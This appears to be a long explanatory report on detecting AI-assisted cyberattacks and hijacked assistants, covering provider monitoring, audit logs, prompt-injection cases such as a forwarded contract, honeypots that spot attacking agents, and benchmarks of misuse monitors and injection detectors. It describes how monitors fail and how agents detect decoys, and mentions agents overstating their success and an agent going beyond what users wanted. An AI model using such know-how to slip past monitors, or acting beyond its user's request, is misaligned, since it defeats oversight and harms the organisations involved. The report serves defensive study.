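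The company that makes a model does not always host it. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude to Amazon's cloud customers, and Anthropic says that Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Most Bedrock customers therefore cannot join the verification programme. Some business customers of AI companies have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict its more permissive cyber models for these customers.

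A provider can also misjudge who its users are. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. If one of those customers had been planning an attack, Anthropic's records would have led to an account that Moonshot controlled.

When attackers run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, on their own machines, no provider can see what they do. Reflection AI has added its probe to two widely used programs for running models, but an attacker who controls the machine can leave it out. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Stricter monitoring by the leading providers may push some attackers towards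 open-weight models. The monitoring would still slow those attackers down as long as the best hosted models remain more capable than open-weight ones.

### The cost to users' privacy

Providers can find attackers only by examining everyone's requests, most of which are innocent. People give assistants their medical questions, unpublished work and employers' source code. Automated checks are less intrusive than a human reader because no person reads most of the conversations they score. But a false alarm may lead a reviewer to open an innocent person's session. In the example of the million coding sessions, a reviewer who opened every flagged session would read about 60 innocent ones for each malicious one.

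Security professionals have particular reasons to worry, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. It is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That system would reduce the number of copies, but Anthropic would lose some of its ability to investigate if it could not look at flagged sessions.

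A provider can see data from users who never chose to send it anything. For example, in traffic that it says Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude, Anthropic saw surveillance footage of a targeted person from one user and working credentials for a Russian government database from another. Anthropic blames the two firms for passing the data on and considers their conduct probably inconsistent with privacy law. Its investigators still learned enough from the requests to describe them in a public report.

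Anthropic's methods offer users some privacy protection. Clio and hierarchical summarisation let investigators start with summaries instead of reading conversations one by one, and Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts in their study. Users still have to trust the company to limit who reads the underlying text, since they cannot see when a reviewer opens their sessions.

### Who decides which cases become public?

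Providers also choose which findings to publish, and they have a commercial interest in the choice. A report of a foiled attack can make a company look vigilant and its model look powerful. Anthropic's September 2026 report also accuses seven Chinese competitors of misusing Claude. The company found no malicious use of its most heavily protected models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a competitor copying a model. The safeguards may have worked, or the company may have missed some attacks.

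Anthropic says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". It argues that it has a responsibility to disclose them, and that doing so helps other developers recognise the same patterns and gives governments and the public a clearer view of new threats. Some of the cases have outside support. For example, Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi method that GTG-20006 used in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

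The study of 832 accounts is broader but also selective. Guru and colleagues do not say how many other accounts Anthropic banned for hacking in the same year. Without that total, or the number of accounts Anthropic investigated and cleared, outsiders cannot work out how common this misuse is or how often the company suspects the wrong person.

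## What can the affected organisations see?

An affected organisation depends mainly on its own records, because the AI provider may never notice the attack or warn the organisation. If an attacker hijacked the organisation's assistant, those records can include what the assistant read and did. The target of an agent-run attack has less evidence, because it sees only network traffic and changes to its systems.

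### Which records does an investigation need?

After a hijacking, an investigator needs the user's request, the content the assistant retrieved, each tool call with its arguments (such as an email's recipient and attachment), the identity the assistant used, and any approval a person gave. Few of these look suspicious alone, so the best evidence is usually a mismatch between them, such as a tool call that the user's request does not explain.

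*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an assistant's work into eight stages and proposes what to record at each. For every document a search returns, the log would include its rank in the results, its author, the connector that supplied it and how recently it changed. It would also include a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which shows whether anyone has edited the document since. Tool results also need checking, because if a field that should contain "true" or "false" contains a sentence of instructions, somebody may have tampered with it.

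These are proposals in a position paper, and some would work better on databases than on email. Zhang and colleagues treat commands in a tool's output as a strong sign of an attack, because tools normally return data. But ordinary business email is full of commands, such as a manager's request to send a signed contract to a client, so a detector that flagged each one would flag much of the mailbox.

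### What do current products log?

Microsoft automatically creates an audit record whenever someone uses Copilot. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record shows who used Copilot, when and where they used it, and which files, sites and other resources Copilot used for its answer. The entry for a resource can include its sensitivity label (a marking such as "confidential"), any policy that blocked Copilot from using it, and a flag showing whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. The flag could lead an investigator to a hostile document, but only if the detector recognised the attack. The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier, and a similar attack today might leave the flag unset.

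Anthropic offers businesses two kinds of record for Claude Code and for Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the first, a single transcript of each session's prompts, responses and tool activity. The second is a stream of events that a company can send to its own log system.

| Record | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Cowork and Claude Code |
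|---|---|---|
| User's request | Conversation and message IDs; another tool retrieves the text | Text in the session transcript |
| Content retrieved | References to files and sites, with labels | Content of web and connector calls |
| Tool calls | A separate operation in the log for agents under Microsoft's Agent 365 | Included in the transcript and the event stream |
| Identity | User | Verified user ID and email address |
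| Approval or refusal | Policy blocks on particular resources | The user's answer to each permission prompt, in the event stream |

The IDs in Microsoft's audit record let an investigator find the right conversation, but the text has to be retrieved separately. For agents built in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft security tool tries to do this. If the company had already deleted the chat, the investigator might know which message started the task but be unable to read it. *Control 3.1*, an independent guide to these logs, explains that Agent 365 records an agent's start and its tool use as different operations, so an investigator has to search for both.

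Last9's *Claude Cowork*, a guide from a monitoring company, explains that all events from one user request share an ID in Claude's event stream. An investigator can use that ID to follow the request through the model's work, the user's decision to accept or reject a tool call, and the result.

Much of what an organisation can see depends on settings that an administrator chose before the attack. Anthropic exports no events until an administrator specifies where to send them. The data-security company Nightfall notes that these events include the full text of prompts and tool calls only if the customer has enabled this. Otherwise, a company could find out after a theft that its assistant had used the mail tool, but have no copy of what it sent. The beta version of the transcript service also leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud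 services.

Automatic logs can have gaps too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a gap in the records of Copilot's access to files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. Microsoft has since fixed it, but for incidents before the fix, a missing entry does not prove that Copilot did not access a file.

An organisation also cannot log an assistant it does not know about. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, cites a survey in which 75% of respondents had discovered unapproved AI tools at work. In one case, an employee of the software company Vercel signed up for an outside AI product with a work account and granted every requested permission. Logs of Vercel's approved assistants would have been little help when attackers later compromised the product's maker, took over the access tokens and got into Vercel's internal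 systems.

Sophos recommends keeping a register of every AI tool, the credentials it can reach and the connections it should need. It also advises companies to treat prompts as a security log. Companies can capture the prompts as traffic leaves the network or in the agent's own software. The log will hold a second copy of whatever employees and their correspondents wrote, so the company needs to protect it as carefully as its mailboxes.

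### Rules about where data can go

Investigators use most of these records after something has gone wrong, but rules on outgoing data can raise an alarm while the assistant is still working, even if nobody has noticed the hidden instruction.

Some rules are based on where data is being sent. Sophos suggests giving each tool a list of permitted destinations and having a separate program enforce the list and hold the credentials, so that the agent chooses only the tool and its inputs. Companies can also search outgoing traffic for passwords and keys, limit how much data leaves, and block websites that are new or that no filtering service has categorised. A blocked request is also useful evidence, since an assistant that tries to contact an unknown server during a routine summary needs investigating.

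Other rules depend on how the data is labelled. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that when Copilot writes something based on labelled documents, the new text inherits the highest label among them. A rule against sending confidential material outside the company can therefore apply to a summary of a contract labelled confidential, but it doesn't protect a contract that nobody labelled.

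Both kinds of rule miss a theft to an approved destination, such as the mailbox of a real supplier that an attacker has taken over. If a company makes the rules stricter, its employees will trigger more alerts through routine work, such as sending contracts to new clients.

### Is the agent behaving unusually?

A company can also check whether an assistant is behaving differently from usual. An assistant that has summarised an employee's mail every Friday for six months without sending anything stands out the first time it sends an attachment. This works best for agents with a narrow job. An employee may ask a general assistant for something new every day, so an unfamiliar action is much weaker evidence of misuse.

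An organisation can recognise an attack from a sequence of events even when no single event is decisive, as in an intrusion described by the security company Darktrace. For a hijacked assistant, the sequence might be a message from a new sender, a contract search that the employee did not request, and an email to an address the company had never used.

Attacks are hard to spot among so many harmless events. Sophos processed 11.8 trillion events from its customers in two weeks. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have produced almost 12 billion false alarms. Sophos passed the events through a series of detectors, combined related alerts and suppressed known harmless ones. That left 81,573 high or critical alerts, which is fewer than 50 per organisation, or at most three or four a day for each. One of them led to the discovery of an attack with password-stealing malware. These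 figures cover all of Sophos's monitoring, so they show how much filtering a security team needs but not how well it would catch a hijacked assistant.

### Decoy documents

Companies can avoid part of this problem by planting decoys, known as canaries. These are false documents, accounts or passwords that nobody needs for their work, and they set off an alarm when someone opens or uses them. Someone might open one by mistake, but an attacker going through the company's files has a good chance of setting off the alarm.

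Assistants can set off false alarms on decoy documents because they open documents on their users' behalf. If an employee asks how to reset a password, the assistant's search might return a decoy that claims to list passwords, which would set off the alarm. An alarm on the use of a false password from the decoy is more reliable, because an assistant can summarise the document without trying to sign in. A company can also put a distinctive phrase in the decoy and look for it in outgoing mail, which would catch an assistant that copied the document to somebody outside.

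A decoy detects only attackers who access it. If a hostile email contains an instruction to fetch one named contract, the assistant may fetch only that contract and never access the decoy.

### The forwarded contract in the logs

In the example of the forwarded contract, the entry in the mail log looked normal. If a hidden instruction in one of the week's messages had caused the theft, full records would contain something like this:

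| Record | What it would contain | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A request to summarise the week's mail | Only beside the tool calls, because it does not mention sending anything |
| Content retrieved | Dozens of messages, one with an instruction to forward the contract | Yes, if the log includes the text |
| Tool calls | Many requests to read messages, then one to send the contract outside | Yes, beside the user's request |
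| Identity | The employee's account and a valid token | No |
| Approval | None, or a click on a confirmation screen | Not if the company lets the assistant send without asking |
| Mail server's log | A message with an attachment to an outside address | Only if the company rarely writes to that address |
| Sensitivity label | "Confidential", if somebody had applied it | Yes, if a rule covers outgoing mail |

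It is most useful to compare the employee's request with the assistant's tool calls, because this shows that the assistant did something the employee had not asked for. The retrieved text can then show what prompted the action. A company that kept only identities and mail logs would see only normal entries and could not explain what happened.

If the connector had added a hidden recipient, as in the postmark-mcp theft, the request and the tool calls would match. The investigator would have to compare the tool calls with the mail server's log to find the added recipient. It therefore helps to have logs from two systems that an attacker cannot alter through the same connector.

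### Can a target tell that an agent is attacking?

If an attacker gets in, the target can record the commands that run on its machines, but a person could have typed most of them. Sophos finds that AI assistance is invisible in the technical records of many incidents and concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

The target still benefits from recognising an agent, mainly because it then knows how little time it has. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, lists three common characteristics of agents: they make decisions faster, rapidly change requests that have failed, and use credentials they have only just discovered. The FBI uses "super intelligence" here to mean agents that run on models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

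How an agent recovers from errors is more distinctive than its speed. A simple scanner works through a fixed list whatever the server replies, while a person needs time to read an error message and think of another approach. If a failed request is followed a few seconds later by a sensibly corrected one, an agent is a likely explanation, although a well-written script can also handle errors it expects.

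Agents are not always quick, either. A summary on the news site daily.dev describes a session that a researcher recorded on a decoy web server. A visitor using the anonymity network Tor made 58 requests in bursts over 19 minutes, or about one every 20 seconds on average. The visitor switched between tools, picked out false credentials hidden in the page and changed strategy partway through. The researcher took this combination as a sign of an agent, but nobody confirmed who or what the visitor was.

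### Honeypots for agents

Researchers use decoy systems called honeypots to study attackers. Legitimate users have no reason to visit one, so its owner can treat nearly all its traffic as hostile and focus on working out what kind of attacker sent it.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to count agents. The researchers ran deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses and planted instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary program would ignore. A human attacker could also follow the instructions, so they measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type.

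The servers in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months, and only 8 possible agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds, and the researchers thought it was probably a person who had played along. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, 3 of which had also passed the timing test.

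That is less than one possible agent per million interactions, but it's a poor estimate of how common agents were. The method counted only agents that obeyed the planted instructions. Reworr and Volkov also monitored only one type of public service, so they could have missed agents that attackers aimed at particular organisations. The 1.7-second figure came from agents that used GPT-4o, and newer models that reason for longer before acting could be mistaken for people.

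Newer models also recognise planted instructions more often. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) ran 30 simulated attacks against a decoy that contained an instruction to report which model was behind the attack. None of the agents named its real model. In all 21 runs that the researchers could judge fairly, the agents identified the instruction as a prompt injection, and in 12 of them they also called the system a trap, which would have alerted a real attacker that somebody was watching.

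The agents still reacted to the planted instruction, sending 27 replies that were empty, false or placeholders. A defender could infer from any reply that an agent was present, which was all Palisade's first test checked for. The old method can therefore still help detect agents, but it carries a high risk of exposing the honeypot.

Pasquini and colleagues instead built decoy services that reveal an agent's identity through normal-looking use. Agents often gave their model's name when a service requested it as a routine detail. The researchers also compared the agents' writing with samples from 15 known models and examined small technical differences between harnesses (the software around the model).

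| What the researchers tried to identify | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 15 | The name the agent gave | 84–90% |
| Model, out of 15 | Writing style | 36–54% |
| Model, out of 15 | Name first, otherwise writing style | 90–92% |
| Harness, out of 4 | Technical behaviour | 92% |

Most correct identifications of the model came from agents that gave the right name. When the researchers told six models to lie, the models gave the right name in only 8% of runs, but their writing style still identified them in 77%. The conditions were easier than in the main test, because the researchers used one task and their classifier had already seen every model, harness and task. Writing style is a useful second source of evidence, but in the main test it was wrong about half the time or more.

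A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1, a model the researchers had not tested. The researchers describe such findings as sparse so far. Their method works only if an agent uses a decoy, so it provides no information about attacks that go directly to the real systems. Attackers can also look for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it had clues about what to look for, and 19% of the time without them.

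### Using decoys to stop or slow an attack

A company can place a decoy, or honeypot, on its own network that works whichever model sets it off. Schoenhentz (2026), in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, tested this on a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. Trapster, the company behind the test, connected its honeypot to a firewall. When an AI agent scanned the network and touched the honeypot, the firewall automatically blocked the agent's address.

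This was a single demonstration by a company that sells honeypots, and the agent was not trying to avoid them. Blocking an address is also less effective against an attacker who can change it, as the agents in Google's six-hour credential theft did. Still, a scan of every machine on a network will normally include the decoy, and an automatic block takes effect without waiting for an analyst.

Other researchers try to keep the attacking agent busy. *Honeyval* (2026) compared ordinary honeypots, which follow fixed rules, with ones that use a language model to write their replies. Most attacking agents spent longer on the language-model honeypots, which gave the defender more of the agents' behaviour to study. On average, the honeypot's model also cost less to run than the attacker's.

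Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine ways of wasting an agent's time on seven models in a controlled cloud environment. With all nine in place, OpenAI's Astra ran for almost nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. But it still completed some, and one method used alone, a false security report, led Astra to its first objective sooner. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The test also had a two-hour limit, and a more patient attacker might do better.

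### What has changed, and what has not?

Sophos's report draws on investigations and monitoring for more than 625,000 customers, so it gives a wider view than any one case. Sophos concludes that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, and that evidence of new kinds of attack is "limited rather than absent". Attackers still have to get in, move between systems and take data out through channels that defenders can observe.

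The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks using ARTEX, an open-source system of agents that its developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Attackers have used it since at least August, including to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI could match the activity it observed to techniques already listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting well-known website flaws. In some cases, ordinary endpoint protection (security software on each machine) blocked the agents' attempts to reach the most important servers.

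The time available to defenders has changed much more. In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Sophos's testers used an agent to map accounts and permissions on an internal network in three hours instead of three days. In other cases, attackers exploited one software flaw within 24 hours of a working example being published, and another within 36 hours of its disclosure. In June, CISA cut the deadline for US federal agencies to fix the highest-risk flaws to three days, partly because of AI.

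Agents can also be easy to notice. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to trigger alerts, but the attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. Sophos gives the example of a company whose AI tools recommend how to contain an attack within minutes, but whose rules then require a change request, a maintenance window and a wait of up to 48 hours. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automatically cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and have staff review the decision afterwards. A false alarm then does more harm, because it may lock an employee out or take a working server offline.

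Sophos has an interest in concluding that existing defences still work, because it sells them. Its July report also described fully autonomous campaigns as unconfirmed at scale before Google reported its first fully automated attack in November. Neither point undermines the finding about methods, which the FBI's account of ARTEX supports independently.

### Why do malware signatures count for less?

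A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known malicious program, such as a hash of the file or a sequence of bytes inside it. Signatures work well when many attackers use the same program for months. If an attacker rebuilds the program, the signature may no longer match, even though the program does the same thing. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt their malware whenever a security product caught it.

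Sophos found a larger operation of this kind inside a customer's network in May 2026. An attacker it calls STAC6994 had about a dozen agents writing malware and testing it on virtual machines with different security products installed. The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques, and each round built on the results of the last. Sophos estimates that the agents did weeks of work in days. In their notes, the agents claimed almost complete success against the security products. The evidence did not fully support this claim, but the attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

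Some malware gets its commands from an AI service instead of containing them. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, used a hosted language model to write commands for each machine it infected, so an analyst who examined the file could not read them in advance. Sophos considers the malware's connections to the AI service one of the few reliable ways to detect it. If a company's accounting server has never used an AI service, the company can investigate the first such connection, but on a developer's computer it would be hard to pick out among hundreds of legitimate ones.

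Network addresses also go out of date. The FBI published more than a hundred in its December notice, but warned organisations to check them before blocking them because cloud companies may reassign them to innocent customers. Some ARTEX traffic includes the tool's name in the text that identifies a program to a website, but attackers may change that text.

Attackers can replace their programs more easily than their actions, because however often agents rebuild a program, they still need to sign in with stolen credentials, look up accounts, open files and send the data out. Records of those steps can reveal a new device, an employee's account connecting to fifty servers in a minute, or a large transfer at night. An attacker who gains control of a machine may delete its logs, so a company needs to keep copies on a separate system that the attacker cannot access with the same credentials.

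Attackers sometimes leave much better evidence by mistake. Sophos could describe STAC6994's agents in detail because the attacker had left the development system on a device investigators could examine. In a similar case cited by Pasquini and colleagues, Unit 42 identified an attacker's model and harness from session logs and configuration files the attacker had accidentally exposed.

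## How well do monitors work when they are measured?

Nobody can read every agent session, so providers and deploying organisations rely on monitors, which are separate systems that read an agent's activity and flag what looks harmful. Some monitors are trained classifiers or probes like those providers run. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to assess how suspicious the activity is.

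Researchers test a monitor on sessions they already know to be harmful or harmless and count how many of each it flags. The results depend heavily on which sessions they choose and what they ask the monitor to judge.

### A benchmark for two kinds of misuse

Most earlier tests covered one kind of attack at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) puts indirect prompt injections in the same format as harmful tasks that a user has split into requests that each look innocent. GTG-1002's framework split tasks this way.

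The three Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts. For the split-up jobs, they took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from an earlier dataset and had the language model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls. They made a harder version of each harmful transcript by mixing in harmless requests. They also made 1,644 versions in which the agent refuses partway through.

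The 2,828 injection transcripts continue recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In every transcript, the agent reads a hidden instruction. It obeys the instruction in 1,881 transcripts and ignores it in the other 947, which serve as the harmless cases.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which rated how suspicious messages were on a scale from 1 to 10. An alarm goes off when a score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

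One of their measures, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also measured recall, the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.

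### Judging the conversation or the agent's actions

Two monitors could read the same full conversation, but one rated how malicious the tasks were overall and the other rated the agent's current action. On split-up jobs they did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On injections, the monitor that rated the tasks overall scored 0.521, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, while the one that rated the agent's current action scored 0.985.

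The gap arises because the harmless injection transcripts also contain the hidden instruction, so a monitor that judges the conversation finds malicious text whether or not the agent obeys it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score of 10, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. In the forwarded contract example, such a monitor might raise the same alarm if the assistant had read the hidden instruction and ignored it.

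The monitor may therefore have detected injections despite its AUC of 0.52. A security team may well want to know about a hostile email sent to its staff, even if the attack failed, but that alarm is much less urgent than one about an assistant that is sending out a contract.

The pattern held when the researchers used other language models as monitors. Across nine models, the version that judged the conversation never exceeded an AUC of 0.71 on injections. The version that judged actions scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on ten models, with the smallest model scoring lowest.

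Ready-made safety classifiers also did worse on injections. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.913 on split-up jobs and 0.803 on injections, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.897 and 0.634. These classifiers look for categories of harmful content, none of which covers an assistant acting on an instruction its user never gave.

### Did the alarm come at the right time?

An alarm counts toward AUC and recall whenever it is raised, even after the data has been stolen. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured whether the first alarm fell within a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent achieves the attacker's overall goal.

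In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts an email to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The window for a timely alarm opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the company's financial information to the attacker. An alarm at message 14, when the agent has only drafted the email, counts as early, and one at message 71 counts as late.

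The table shows results for four monitors that used Gemma 4.

| What the monitor read and judged | Split-up jobs flagged at all | First flag in the window, split-up jobs | First flag in the window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message; its action | 78% | 33% | 62% |
| Full conversation; the tasks overall | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Full conversation; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 95% |
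| Suspicious quotes picked out by another model call | 93% | 50% | 90% |

On split-up jobs, the monitors that judged actions placed their first flag in the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases. When they missed the window, they usually flagged too early and rarely too late. Even these percentages are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they instead set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share for the monitor that read the full conversation and judged actions fell from 43% to 21%.

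Many of the early flags would still have been useful. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 were raised during preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's credentials. Two were raised at steps that were already harmful, so the window should have started earlier, and one was clearly a mistake. A company might want an alarm before the phishing email goes out, but a reviewer who sees only a draft has less evidence to act on, and the user might be preparing a training exercise for staff.

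Injections leave much less room for early or late alarms because their window is typically only two messages long. The agent announces what it will do in the first message and does it in the second. A monitor that runs after the tool call may correctly identify the theft but be unable to stop it.

### Alarms about requests the agent refused

Pramod and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent recognises a split-up job and refuses to continue. They copied each harmful transcript up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that step with a refusal, so the agent did nothing harmful under their definition.

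Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, almost always because of preparation before the refusal. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% on nine of the ten models, and it usually rated the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal often names the suspected crime, and a monitor that checks for malicious intent can treat this as confirmation.

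The researchers count these flags as false alarms, but whether they are depends on what the monitor is for. A provider looking for malicious customers has good reason to investigate someone who tried to steal passwords, even if the agent refused. But if a company needs its reviewers to stop thefts in progress, these flags would make them spend time on attacks that had already failed.

### How far do the benchmark results carry over?

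The transcripts are synthetic, and Gemma 4 wrote most of them. No real tools ran, and the model had access to the attacker's goal when it generated the tool results, so the transcripts may contain clues that a real session would lack. The researchers tested for some such clues and found no sign that monitors relied on them, but others may remain.

Language models also labelled the start of most harm windows on split-up jobs. Two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Their labels sometimes differed on whether an action was harmful at all, as people's might too.

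The benchmark's harmless split-up tasks were ordinary ones, but a provider also has to distinguish attackers from penetration testers, whose work looks much more like an intrusion. The benchmark scores each transcript separately, so it doesn't measure how well a provider could connect small jobs across sessions or accounts. Pramod and colleagues expect their results to overestimate safety because real attackers can invent methods that a fixed benchmark doesn't include.

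### Why a small false-positive rate can still be too high

Two thirds of the transcripts in the injection part of the benchmark are harmful. If a monitor caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. In a service where attacks are rare, almost all of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

Suppose again that 100 of a million sessions are harmful, as in the example of Reflection AI's probe, and that a provider's monitor has a recall of 95%. These invented numbers show how the false-positive rate affects the people who review alarms.

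| False-positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

If each alarm took five minutes to review, a false-positive rate of 10% would require more than 8,300 hours of work, or over four years for one full-time reviewer. A rate of 0.1% would require about 91 hours. The provider would miss five harmful sessions in either case.

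The table holds recall at 95% as false alarms fall, which is unrealistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged actions as the monitor, a threshold of 9 out of 10 wrongly flagged 14.5% of the harmless split-up tasks. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. The test had only about 130 harmless transcripts, so the true false-positive rate at a threshold of 10 could still be as high as 2%.

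Many monitors in the benchmark could not keep false alarms low enough for a busy service. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts because this was the tightest limit that most of the monitors could meet. They also tried a 2% limit on three of the main monitors that used Gemma 4, each on both kinds of attack. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the 2% limit.

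### Detectors that screen what an agent reads

Organisations can also put a small detector between an agent and its tools to remove injected text before the agent reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors on three public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, imitate an agent's tools. The third, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

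Liu collected tool results that were certain to be harmless by running the benchmarks' correct sequences of tool calls with no attack and no language model. A detector called PIGuard gave one of these results, a message confirming that a password had been updated, the highest possible score for an injection.

The table shows how often five of the detectors raised false alarms at their normal settings, and how many injections they caught when Liu allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

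| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

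An agent typically reads several tool results per task, and one false alarm can stop the task. A detector that wrongly flags about 30% of results can therefore block 60% or more of an agent's tasks.

The detector PIGuard scored highest on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu left out the attacks PIGuard had seen, but the test still used the same kinds of emails and tables. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks without having trained on either, probably because its training data included instructions hidden in documents and tool results.

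Training on an attack's wording was not enough for PIGuard to detect it reliably inside a tool result. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When Liu put the texts inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 texts and 55.8% of the attacks that used the other nine.

False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a company can learn a lot about them by running a detector on its own agent's harmless tool results. It can be less confident about how many attacks the detector will catch. Liu used fixed attacks from public collections and set each detector's threshold on the test data, and both choices favour the detectors.

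Liu's better results are consistent with the AUC of 0.52 in the Oxford benchmark because the two studies score detectors differently. Liu counts any detection of a hidden instruction as a success, whatever the agent does next, but Pramod and colleagues count a detection as a mistake if the agent ignores the instruction.

In a test on hacking, Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text of sessions. With both set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Here too, some of the probe's lead may come from resemblance between its training sessions and the test.

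### What do figures from live use add?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor in a real product. Claude Code used to require user approval for most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot lead it to approve a dangerous command.

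The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
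| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Careful reasoning by the classifier removed most of the false alarms but let through about three times as many data thefts. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases were the agent's own errors, so they don't show how often the classifier would miss an attacker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

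A false-positive rate of 0.4% per tool call leads to a much higher rate per session. If errors were independent, a session with 100 tool calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent can usually try a safer approach, but it would be a serious problem if a security analyst had to investigate every block.

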